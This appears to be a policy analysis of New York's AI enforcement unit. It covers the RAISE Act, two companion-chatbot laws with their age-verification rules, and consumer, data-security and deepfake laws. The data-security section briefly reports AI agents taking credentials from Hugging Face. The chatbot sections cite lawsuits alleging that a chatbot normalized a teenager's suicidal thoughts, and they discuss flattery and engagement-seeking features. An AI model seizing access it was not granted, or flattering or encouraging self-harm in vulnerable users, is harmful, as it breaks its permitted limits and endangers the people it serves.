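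The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), a nonprofit that supported Trump's side in the appeal, objects that section 63(12) punishes even immaterial untruths told without bad intent or negligence. NCLA's *People of New York v. Trump Amicus Win* (2025) also argues that this discourages innocent people. The materiality requirement answers the objection about immaterial untruths, but not the one about innocent mistakes. The RAISE Act allows a safety claim that a company reasonably believed, yet the state might call the same claim fraud under section 63(12). A judge would have good reason to resist that reading, since it would make the RAISE Act's good-faith defense nearly worthless.

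Both sides' appeals are now before New York's highest court (New York Court of Appeals, *People etc. by Letitia James, etc. v Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Trump's lawyers argue that the state has previously used the law only against persistent fraud or illegality that caused widespread consumer deception and harm (Simpson, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*, 2026). They also point out that none of the lenders or insurers complained. Seventeen attorneys general have filed a brief supporting James. *Attorney General Bonta Joins Amicus Brief Supporting State's Right to Seek Accountability* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the brief defends their role in policing fraud even in private deals between sophisticated parties.

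The outcome could greatly affect the ASSET Unit. If the court limits section 63(12) to widespread consumer harm, a company that skipped a safety test could argue that no consumer was harmed as a result. The state might still win by arguing that skipping the test was illegal, depending on how the court words its ruling. Until the court decides, a company facing a demand under section 63(12) has some reason to delay settling.

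### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

It is easy to argue that the penalties are too small. An AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $960 million a week. If a new model accounts for 5% of that, skipping a promised test to release it a week early brings in about $48 million that week, though the company would have earned some of that later anyway. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. If the company thought the state had a one-in-four chance of proving the breach, the expected penalty would be at most $250,000.

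This reasoning is weaker for the cheaper duties. Sending DIGIT a summary on time or publishing a justification for a changed framework costs a large company very little, so even a modest penalty makes it worth assigning someone to the job. Capped penalties deter least when a promise is expensive to keep, and the expensive promises, such as running long safety tests or limiting a profitable model, are also the most likely to prevent a disaster.

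The other view is that the penalty is a small part of the harm a lawsuit does to a company. Before suing Trump, James's office reviewed millions of pages of documents and interviewed more than 65 witnesses, according to Moulton. A similar investigation of a laboratory would take up executives' time and could put embarrassing internal messages into a public court file. Customers who buy AI systems for hospitals or banks might then reconsider buying from that laboratory.

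Private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but an investor or an injured person could use the state's evidence in a suit under another law, where the act's caps would not apply. The Attorney General could also add a claim under the state's ban on deceptive business practices, which allows injunctions and restitution, according to the New York State Legislature.

For a large laboratory, these wider consequences probably deter more than the penalties do, but they are unpredictable. A company that already has a poor reputation for safety may lose little from more bad publicity. Litigation is also slow. James began investigating Trump's company in March 2020, and the case was still on appeal in November 2026. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. Early court orders can partly make up for the delay. In the Trump case, the trial judge ordered the appointment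 of a monitor about six weeks after James sued.

Higher caps would still help, particularly if they rose with revenue. A cap of 1% of annual revenue would be $5 million for a company at the $500 million revenue floor and $500 million for one with $50 billion in revenue. Only the legislature could make that change.

Many cases may never reach a judge, because the Executive Law lets the Attorney General accept a company's written assurance that it will stop the conduct. The assurance can include payment of the state's investigation costs. If the company later breaks the assurance, evidence of the breach is enough to establish that it violated the underlying law, unless the company can rebut it. An assurance that specified which tests the company would run and by when could therefore be easier to enforce than the company's own framework.

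## The laws on companion chatbots

New York has two laws on chatbots that behave like companions, and the ASSET Unit will help enforce both. The first took effect on November 5, 2025, and requires companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. The second, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans a dozen kinds of feature for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. Neither law has a computing or revenue threshold, so both can apply to a small startup as well as OpenAI.

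### The law already in force

The first law covers AI companions, which New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) describes as AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. A system qualifies only if it remembers past conversations and preferences to personalize later conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that simulates a romantic partner but forgets everything when the user closes it could therefore fall outside the law.

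The law also excludes customer service bots, tools that businesses use internally, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could claim the last exclusion by arguing that its product is a work tool, even if many customers confide in it. That argument would be weaker if the company's advertisements showed people discussing their breakups with the assistant.

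New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a covered companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. The chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Assembly Member Bores compared this to the duty of some professionals to report that a person is at risk, according to WSKG (2025). The chatbot's duty is much lighter, since it only has to refer the user to help, and the company does not have to alert a parent or end the conversation.

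According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702*, the reminder that the user is not communicating with a human must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening reminder need not appear more than once a day. These rules apply to adults as well as teenagers. A teenager who opened an app at 4 p.m. and talked until 11 would see the reminder at 4, 7 and 10.

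Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement*, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. A company that violated the law for a full year could owe about $5.5 million. Penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund. The law does not expressly let users sue, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

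Hochul publicized the law in November 2025 and warned that young people who turn to AI for friendship may be at risk, according to WSHU (2025). A year later, StateScoop and FingerLakes1 covered the ASSET Unit's launch without mentioning any case under the law. Such a case should be fairly easy to build, because an investigator can open an account, type a message about suicide and record the reply. Most RAISE Act violations, by contrast, happen where only employees can see them.

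### Why lawmakers went further

The first law leaves the design of companion apps almost untouched. It allows a chatbot to tell a lonely 13-year-old that it loves her, as long as it also displays the reminders and has a suicide protocol. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, urged lawmakers to give that law time to work before passing another. The second bill still passed both houses in June 2026, unanimously in the Assembly.

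Supporters relied on accounts of individual deaths and surveys of how many teenagers use chatbots. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the governor's office cited a Common Sense Media survey. In that survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's online safety and helped develop the bill, so it was not neutral.

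A June 2026 study by RAND, a research organization, asked more directly about emotional support and found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (reported in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). These figures measure use, not whether the users ended up better or worse off. A chatbot may have given some of them good advice that they would not have sought from an adult.

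The evidence of harm came mainly from lawsuits and bereaved families. Bores cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His family has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT normalized his suicidal thoughts and raised suicide far more often than he did. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, at the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he planned to harm himself. The two accounts may be about the same boy.

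In the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, the bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, also pointed to settlements by Google and the companion chatbot maker Character.AI. The settled lawsuits concerned minors, some of whom had died. A settlement is not a court finding that a chatbot caused a death, and a few cases cannot show how common such harm is.

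This evidence supports some parts of the new law better than others. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide is justified without a controlled trial. The bans on flattery and long-term memory depend on two further claims, that these features make a child more attached to the chatbot and that the attachment does harm. Both are plausible, but surveys of use and lawsuits over individual deaths cannot separate the effect of memory from the effects of everything else a chatbot does.

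### What the new law bans

The full list is in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). For a user the ban protects, a company may not provide design features that, at any point in an interaction:

- suggest that the chatbot, or a character it plays, is human, alive or capable of human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
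- present its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, or go beyond a direct response when the user raises them
- use health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session
- deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
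- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the Attorney General identifies by regulation
- encourage or help with suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, or illegal drinking or drug use
- encourage the user to keep conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid help from professionals or appropriate adults
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
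- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The eighth item lets James add to the list by writing rules, which only DIGIT can do under the RAISE Act. If companies replaced flattery with a new way to make a chatbot feel like a friend, she could add it without waiting for the legislature. She could ban a feature only if it simulated companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or deceived minors; considering it bad for children would not be enough. The deception test is fairly easy to meet, because the law counts anything with a tendency to deceive even "credulous and unthinking minors."

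Her office also helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). She will enforce the law and can extend it by regulation. Her office's role in the drafting should help the ASSET Unit, since its lawyers can ask colleagues what a clause was meant to do, though a judge will give more weight to the enacted text.

The ban's starting date is unclear. The date in the printed text is January 1, 2027, and Levy (2026) gave the same date in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Three weeks later, the Attorney General's office gave the date as June 2027. Hochul may have agreed with lawmakers to change it by a chapter amendment, as she did with the RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that an approval memo accompanies the law and could explain the difference.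 If the later date depends on an amendment that has not yet passed, the ban could technically begin on January 1. But only James can enforce it, and she is unlikely to sue over conduct that her office has said is not yet covered.

### Which products and users it covers

The new law applies to far more products than the first one. It covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs." That describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as apps sold as friends or romantic partners. Bot Mutiny is cautious about whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots, because no court or regulation has confirmed that it does, but the definition is hard to read in a way that excludes them.

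The exemptions are also narrower. A chatbot for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance is exempt only if it is "unable to respond" on other topics. A homework helper that can also discuss a student's parents' divorce does not qualify, even if it is marketed only for homework. Tools that businesses use internally are exempt even if they can respond on other topics.

The ban protects every user in New York unless the company does not know the user to be under 18 and has used an approved method to determine that they are not. The second condition is important because many child safety laws apply only when a company knows that a user is a child, which gives it a reason not to ask. Under this law, a company that never checks ages must apply the ban to all its users in New York, including adults.

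If a 17-year-old passes a proper age check by mistake, the company may lawfully offer the banned features because it does not know that the user is a minor. The answer is less clear if the user later tells the chatbot that they are in eleventh grade. The law requires "actual knowledge" but does not specify whether a company knows what a user has told only its chatbot. The state would have a strong argument that the company knew if the chatbot started adjusting its answers to suit a high school student.

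Whether the ban protects a user depends on where they are rather than where they live. It covers a tourist in Manhattan but not a teenager from Queens who uses a chatbot while on vacation in Florida.

### How the age checks work

The law's approved methods come from the SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 New York law that restricts addictive social media feeds for minors. James's office published the final rules for that act on July 28, 2026, and they take effect on January 25, 2027, according to Biometric Update.

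A company can check an identity document, or it can estimate a user's age from other information. ZwillGen, a law firm, says this could include activity on the platform and information linked to an email address or phone number. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that one provider, Verifymy, scans a user's face or looks up where their email address has been used before. For example, an email address that a mortgage lender has on file probably belongs to an adult.

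The rules limit how often a method of checking age may mistake a minor for an adult. The limit is 1% for children aged 8 to 13, 2% at ages 14 and 15, 8% at 16, and 15% at 17. If 1,000 seventeen-year-olds took a test and each got a clear result, the method could class up to 150 of them as adults and stay within the limit. Each method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it and pass certification every year.

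According to Winecoff's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (2026), a company that offers an age-check method using government identification must generally also offer one that does not. If every method gives an unclear result, the company may presume that the user is an adult unless it otherwise knows that the user is a minor. It is uncertain whether this presumption applies to chatbots, since the chatbot law requires a company to "determine" that the user is not a known minor.

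The law requires companies to offer more than one way to check age only to the extent that the necessary regulations are not in effect, although news reports on the signing described this as a definite requirement. Under this fallback provision, a company needs at least two methods, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

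If the chatbot law takes effect in June, the SAFE rules will have been in force for more than four months. Winecoff notes that those rules do not generally require several methods, so a company could argue that one is enough, provided it does not rely on government identification. The state could reply that the fallback still applies until James issues regulations under the chatbot law too, because the text mentions both sets of rules. James could settle the question by writing the requirement into a regulation before June.

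A company may use the information it collects for an age check only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires keeping it. So it cannot keep a selfie to train a face recognition model. It can presumably keep a note that the user passed, because otherwise it would have to repeat the check at every visit.

### A friendly assistant and a user of unknown age

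Suppose someone in Buffalo uses a general-purpose assistant that remembers past conversations and has a warm manner. The company has never checked the user's age. The first law might not apply, because the company markets the assistant for research and office work. The new law does apply, so the company must either confirm that the user is an adult or change how the assistant behaves.

| What the assistant does now | What would have to change | What the text leaves unclear |
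|---|---|---|
| Says "I'm so happy for you" | It congratulates the user without claiming a feeling | Whether a polite "I'm sorry" suggests a human emotion |
| Says "I'd choose the second laptop" | It compares the laptops without a personal preference | Whether "I recommend" presents an opinion as personal |
| Opens with "Great question!" | It drops routine praise | Whether honest praise for a good essay is flattery |
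| Asks how the user feels about an exam | It waits for the user to mention feelings | How many follow-up questions are a "direct response" |
| Plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson | It explains Lincoln's views in the third person | Whether a clear label would make the role-play acceptable |
| Remembers a nut allergy from last week | It asks again before suggesting a recipe | When one session ends and the next begins |

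The memory rule would probably be the most expensive to follow. It bans using old personal information but not storing it, although Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. The company could therefore leave the user's history on its servers and make it available again after an age check. Until then, it would need to separate personal matters from harmless preferences. For example, a request to avoid mentioning the user's father is probably a personal matter, but a preference for short answers probably is not.

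The same rule could make the assistant less safe. If a user mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday and asked on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a bottle, a careful assistant would connect the two. The new law appears to forbid that, because the first message came from an earlier session. The company could argue that the new law does not override the first law, which requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thinking. A court would probably be sympathetic, but the company's lawyers might not want to rely on that. James should clarify by regulation that crisis detection is exempt, if she can do so without contradicting the statute.

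Chatbots are also unpredictable, so even after retraining, the assistant might tell one user in ten thousand that it missed them. The company would argue that the law bans design features and that a rare slip is not a feature. The state would answer that the law covers outputs "at any point" in an interaction and has no defense for reasonable efforts. The company's reading seems fairer for isolated slips, though it would be less convincing if complaints kept arriving and the company changed nothing.

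Justine Gluck, the policy analyst who compared the California and New York frontier laws, told Levy that the line between ordinary responsiveness and banned behavior is unclear. Because of this, many companies may switch to a plain assistant without memory for every New Yorker who has not passed an age check. They can still offer the warm version to adults who pass, since the new law does not restrict what confirmed adults can be offered.

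### Penalties and the destruction of algorithms

The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the company's profits from breaking the law. She can also ask a court to order the company to stop, including by a preliminary order while the case is under way. Contract terms that waive these liabilities are void. An earlier draft let users sue and claim punitive damages, which the Business Council complained about, but the final text leaves enforcement to her office. It also requires her to run a website for complaints.

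As under the RAISE Act, the maximum penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company gave 10,000 unchecked users a flattering chatbot, the maximum would be $25,000 if the court counted the product as one violation, or $250 million if it counted each user. Counting by user fits the text better, because the law forbids providing the features "to a covered user." The maximum could then far exceed anything the ASSET Unit is likely to win under the RAISE Act, which allows $1 million for a first violation. A judge would be unlikely to award the full amount for flattery that hurt nobody, and a company would surely call it an excessive fine, as two judges called the award against Trump.

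The law also lets a court order the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data." The clearest case would be a company that trained a model on children's face scans it had kept from age checks. A harder case would be a company that trained its next model on conversations in which its companion app had used banned emotional questions to draw out a child's secrets. The state could argue that the company had obtained those conversations unlawfully.

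The text does not specify how much of a model's training data must be unlawful before a court can order its destruction. Read literally, it could allow a court to order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train because of a few thousand conversations. Few judges would go that far if the company could retrain the model or remove the part that used the data. But even a small chance of losing a flagship model could worry a large company more than the fines, and gives it a good reason to keep conversations with unchecked users out of its training data.

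## Scams, data security and other consumer laws

Most businesses that misuse AI have never trained a frontier model, and many don't run a chatbot. The ASSET Unit can still take action against them under the state's general law against deceptive, unfair and abusive practices, its data security law, and newer rules on AI-generated performers and intimate images. All of these laws are already in force, and most apply to ordinary businesses such as car dealers as well as to AI companies such as OpenAI.

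| Law | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 349 of the General Business Law | Bans deceptive, unfair and abusive practices | Businesses that deal with the public | Up to $5,000 per violation, plus restitution and court orders |
| SHIELD Act, security rule | Requires reasonable safeguards for private information | Businesses that own or license New Yorkers' private information | Up to $5,000 per violation, plus court orders |
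| SHIELD Act, breach notices | Requires notice to affected people, generally within 30 days | The same businesses | Up to $20 per missed notice, capped at $250,000 |
| Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act | Requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers | Businesses that knowingly use them in their advertisements | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for each later one |
| Intimate-image laws | Ban spreading intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones | Mainly the person who spreads the image | A misdemeanor conviction, damages to the victim, removal orders |

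### Deceptive, unfair and abusive practices

Section 349 has banned deceptive business practices since 1970, and the FAIR Business Practices Act extended the ban to unfair and abusive ones on February 17, 2026. New York General Business Law's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026) defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A practice is abusive if it makes a product's terms materially harder to understand or takes unreasonable advantage of someone, for example by exploiting their reasonable belief that the business is acting in their interests.

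The new categories suit AI products because the state no longer has to show that anyone was misled. Suppose an AI shopping agent steers users to sellers that pay its maker a commission. If the maker never claimed that the agent was impartial, the state could have trouble proving deception. It would have an easier time proving abusiveness, since people who let software choose for them generally expect it to choose for their benefit.

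The Attorney General's own examples are more traditional. *Businesses Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) lists student loan servicers that steer borrowers into the most expensive repayment plans and car dealers that add hidden fees. It also suggests that companies that use AI in pricing could attract the office's attention, partly because the FAIR Act referred to emerging technologies. That reference is not in section 349, and lawmakers have since repealed the statement of purpose where it presumably appeared. The repeal makes little difference here, because an unfair practice is unlawful whether a person or software carries it out.

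The repeal was part of a chapter amendment that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. Cubita and Turetsky (2026), in *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, explain that the amendment also kept an older court-made rule that the conduct must be "consumer-oriented," which roughly means that it affects the public and is more than a private dispute between two businesses. The original FAIR Act would have freed the Attorney General from that limit, but under the New York State Senate's text, the amendment took effect on the same date as the Act, so the broader version apparently never applied. Section 349 would probably not help a hospital that negotiated its own contract for a faulty diagnostic system, but it might help people who downloaded a faulty symptom-checking app.

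New York General Business Law's *Civil penalty* (2023) sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The maximum rises to $15,000 or three times the restitution owed, whichever is greater, only when the governor declares an emergency because of a market disruption such as a power failure. If a court counted each customer as a violation, 2,000 customers would bring the ordinary maximum to $10 million, equal to the maximum for four violations of the RAISE Act. Customers can sue over deception, but only the Attorney General can sue over unfair or abusive practices. A business has a complete defense if it complies with federal rules governing the practice.

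### Data security

The SHIELD Act covers private information, which includes Social Security numbers, biometric data and passwords for online accounts. A leaked chatbot conversation would be covered only if it contained information of that kind.

New York General Business Law's *Data security protections* gives examples of the safeguards a business should have, such as putting an employee in charge of security, regularly testing important controls, and erasing data it no longer needs. Small businesses may adjust their safeguards to their size. Banks and hospitals that comply with certain data rules for their industries count as compliant.

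The act requires a business to choose service providers that can protect the data and to bind them by contract to do so. A landlord who pastes tenants' applications into a free AI tool without checking what happens to the data could easily break that rule.

The duty falls on whoever holds the data, so when AI agents break into a company, that company may be the one that violated the act. If the credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face in July 2026 included New Yorkers' passwords, James could have asked whether Hugging Face's defenses were reasonable. A judge would probably consider that few companies had faced such an attack.

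A business that discovers a breach must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay, and Warshaw Burstein's *Data Breach Liability in New York* puts the general limit at 30 days. The penalty for missed notices reaches its $250,000 cap at 12,500 people, so a company that hid a breach affecting five million New Yorkers would pay at most five cents per person. The state would usually have more to gain by claiming that the company's security was inadequate.

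### AI-generated performers

The Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act took effect on June 9, 2026. It applies to any company whose advertisements reach New York consumers, wherever it is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, while Amazon and Microsoft opposed it.

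Under the New York State Senate's text, the duty applies to the business that creates the advertisement, and only if it actually knows that a performer is synthetic. A television network or website that only carries the advertisement is not liable. The act exempts audio advertisements, and it exempts promotions for films and video games if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the film or game does.

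If a court counted each undisclosed advertisement as a violation, ten of them would bring $46,000 in penalties, which may be less than the cost of hiring actors for a national campaign. The act does not expressly allow private lawsuits, so the Attorney General or another state agency would likely enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*.

The definition covers only performers that viewers would not recognize as a particular real person. A shampoo advertisement therefore needs a label if it shows an invented model, but not if it shows a fake Taylor Swift. The advertisement with the fake Swift could still violate section 349, because it would deceive customers into thinking she endorsed the shampoo.

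### Intimate images

The unit will help enforce the bans on distributing intimate images, but the main bans give the Attorney General no specific role. Unlawfully distributing such an image is a class A misdemeanor under *N.Y. Penal Law § 245.15*, and MultiState notes that a 2023 law extended the crime to deepfakes. Local district attorneys normally prosecute misdemeanors.

Victims can also sue. New York Civil Rights Law's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication* (2024) covers images spread to harass, annoy or alarm the person shown, and lets the victim ask a court to make a website remove the image. *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*, which covers sexually explicit deepfake videos, does not require proof that the publisher meant to harass. The victim has to show that the publisher knew, or reasonably should have known, that she had not consented, and labeling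 the video as fake is not a defense.

These laws punish people who spread images, so they are poorly suited to a company whose software creates the images. A bill in the New York State Senate would ban "nudification" technology itself. Without such a ban, the unit's best option is probably to argue that releasing an image generator without basic safeguards is an unfair practice.

Other states are testing similar arguments against Grok. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the defendants removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceX Super Intelligence, the Musk company formerly known as xAI, blames "bad actors" and says it promptly tightened its protections.

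A New York suit would face two extra difficulties. First, Grok's image tools reached all users in December 2025 and had caused a global backlash by January, before New York's ban on unfair practices took effect. James would probably have to rely on later conduct or a different law. Second, many of the victims never used Grok, and the March amendment deleted a clause that expressly counted injuries to people other than consumers. The state could answer that the amended law follows the federal meaning of substantial injury, and that in 2015 the Federal Trade Commission accused the operator of a "revenge porn" site of unfairly posting photos of women who were not his customers.

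### A worked investigation

Suppose a retired teacher in Syracuse sees a fake video in which a famous investor appears to recommend a trading app. She transfers $40,000 and then cannot withdraw it. The Attorney General's office already handles complaints, issues subpoenas, reaches settlements and files lawsuits. The ASSET Unit might provide technical help in a case like this, but that is an inference from its announced job of helping other bureaus with technical matters.

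The teacher files a complaint on the office's website. Lawyers who handle investment fraud take the case, probably under both section 349 and the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law.

They then send letters asking the companies that hold evidence to preserve it, starting with the bank, the app's hosting company and the social network that ran the advertisement. These letters are routine, but speed matters more here because a platform may delete a scammer's account. The unit would probably help decide what to ask for. For example, a voice-cloning company could still have the recording its customer uploaded.

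Section 349 allows subpoenas before a lawsuit, and these could reveal who paid for the advertisement and where the money went. The investor can testify that he never recorded the video, but proving who made it is harder. The unit's engineers might match the audio to a voice-cloning company's logs, or show that forty other advertisements used the same clone. Detection software alone would be weaker evidence, because it makes mistakes and cannot identify who made the video. This technical analysis is the most speculative step, because no published case yet shows how the unit works.

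Before suing under section 349, the office must normally give the target ten calendar days to respond, which is long enough for a scammer to move the money. The law makes an exception when the Attorney General seeks a preliminary court order and finds that giving notice would be against the public interest. Her lawyers would surely use that exception here to try to freeze the money. If the scammers are abroad and the money is already gone, the state could win and still recover nothing for the teacher.

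A settlement is more likely with an American company whose tools the scammers used. The state could argue that a voice-cloning company acted unfairly by letting anyone copy a famous voice without checking for consent. The company would reply that the scammers caused the loss, and that voice cloning has real benefits, such as restoring the voices of people who have lost them. The state's case would be much stronger if consent checks were cheap and the company had ignored earlier complaints. The state would have a harder case against the social network, because section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post.

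### What the office had already done

The office's inquiry into Instacart, a grocery delivery company, began before the unit existed. Consumer Reports and two other groups found that the company had enrolled shoppers, without their knowledge, in AI-enabled experiments that could charge some of them up to 23% more. On January 8, 2026, James announced a demand for records, due by January 29, of the tests and the disclosures shoppers saw, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026).

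James relied on the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to state clearly, near the price, when they use a customer's personal data to set it. Godoy (2026) reported that she also asked how Instacart chose the customers for its experiments. The answer could decide the case, because if Instacart assigned shoppers at random, it may not have used their personal data to set prices, and the act might not have required a disclosure. Instacart said it believed it fully complied with the law.

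The press had not reported a settlement or a lawsuit by New York through early December 2026. DoorDash has since agreed to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, just as the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into pricing based on personal data, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*. The sale could give Instacart a reason to settle with New York, since buyers dislike open investigations.

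James's office was also reviewing reports about Grok's sexual images in January, a spokesperson told Axios for *Spotlight on New York* (2026), but it had not brought a case by the time Virginia and Oregon sued. The office had warned the public about fake celebrity endorsements, but coverage of the unit's launch did not connect those warnings to any prosecution or recovered money. So before the launch, the office's publicly reported work on AI consisted mostly of warnings, letters and requests for documents.

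### Where the first cases are likely to arise

The unit will probably bring most of its early cases under these consumer laws and the chatbot rules. The RAISE Act may apply to only five or ten companies, whereas section 349 covers nearly every business that sells to New Yorkers. Scams are also easier to detect, because victims notice missing money and complain, while hardly anyone outside an AI lab can tell when a safety test has been skipped.

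A RAISE Act case could still come first if a company fails to register by January 1, since James might want to make an early example of it. But companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and their own legal departments rarely miss well-publicized deadlines.

Scams will probably produce the most complaints but relatively few lawsuits, because the culprits are hard to find. Data breach cases are more promising, since the company is easy to identify and must notify the Attorney General as well as its customers. False claims about AI products should also be fairly easy to pursue, because the advertisement is evidence.

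The unit may not get public credit for much of this work. If its engineers trace a cloned voice for the bureau that handles investment fraud, the resulting case may carry only that bureau's name.

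## Objections on privacy, speech and secrecy

Little reaction to the ASSET Unit itself has been published. StateScoop's report on the launch quoted James and nobody outside her office. Advocates and trade groups have said far more about the laws the unit will enforce, most of it before the unit existed.

### Supporters and critics

Most of the praise concerns the chatbot law for minors. When the bill passed in June 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, praised James by name and accused the industry of defeating or severely weakening similar bills in other states. Common Sense Media, which had helped develop the bill, thanked her for strongly supporting it.

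Companies objected mainly through their trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Hochul to veto the chatbot bill in its letter *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), and the Business Council of New York State had opposed an earlier draft. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Assembly Member Bores acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups, but no Assembly member voted against the bill.

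Civil-liberties groups have said less about this law. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, came closest. Its *Same old playbook, new target* criticizes a different New York bill, S 5668, which would make every user verify their age before chatting and fine companies when a misleading or harmful reply leads to harm. Some of its arguments also apply to the new law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has long opposed online age checks in general, and the New York Civil Liberties Union had taken no widely reported position on the chatbot bill by early December 2026.

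### Objections to the unit itself

Abolishing the unit would not end age checks or make incident reports public, because the legislature set the rules on both and James could enforce them without the unit. Critics who want those rules changed need to persuade lawmakers or judges.

Two objections do concern the unit. The first is that it will both propose policy and enforce the law, so it could recommend laws that expand its own work. This worry is fairly mild, because enforcement lawyers often know best where a law has failed, and the legislature still has to vote on whatever they propose.

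The second objection, that an elected official will choose the unit's targets, is more serious. An investigation is expensive and embarrassing even if it never leads to a lawsuit, and the RAISE Act's ban on misleading statements gives James a reason to examine what executives say in public. A company that received a subpoena after its chief executive criticized her might wonder whether it was retaliation.

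Courts offer some protection against investigations that punish speech. In May 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order blocking an investigation by the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, into Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had criticized the social network X. The court found that the investigation was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company could make the same argument against New York, but it would need evidence of a retaliatory motive, which is hard to find when the state has made an ordinary request for documents.

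### Age checks and anonymous adults

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they have not mentioned to anyone else. An age check could connect those conversations to a name or a face. The Business Council of New York State objects that the chatbot law requires age checks for all users, including adults, and makes companies collect sensitive data about them. It prefers California's approach, which gives a company extra duties toward children only when it knows that a user is a child.

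In October 2025, the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and might have obtained about 70,000 users' photos of government identification. Some users had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

The Business Council overstates one point, because an adult who refuses an age check can still use the version of the chatbot designed for minors. That version lacks flattery and memory. Losing the flattery might not matter much, but losing the memory could matter a great deal to, for example, someone who uses a chatbot to keep track of a chronic illness and would have to describe the same symptoms again every day.

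Supporters can answer that nobody has to show a passport and that companies must delete what they collect. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because the chatbot law's fallback rule requires only a method that avoids government identification or one that is anonymous, not a method that does both. A company could therefore offer a passport scan with an email lookup as the alternative, even though the email address may contain the person's full name.

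James could fix this with a regulation requiring every company to offer an age check by an outside firm, which would tell the chatbot company only whether the user is an adult. The outside firm would know who the user was but would not see the conversations, and the chatbot company would not learn the user's name from the check. The two firms would have to be independent, and someone would have to verify that they were not sharing data.

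The deletion rule is stronger, since it leaves much less for a hacker to steal. However, it exempts information that another law requires a company to keep, which could matter in litigation. In 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and others. A similar order could cover face scans if someone sued over how a company checked ages.

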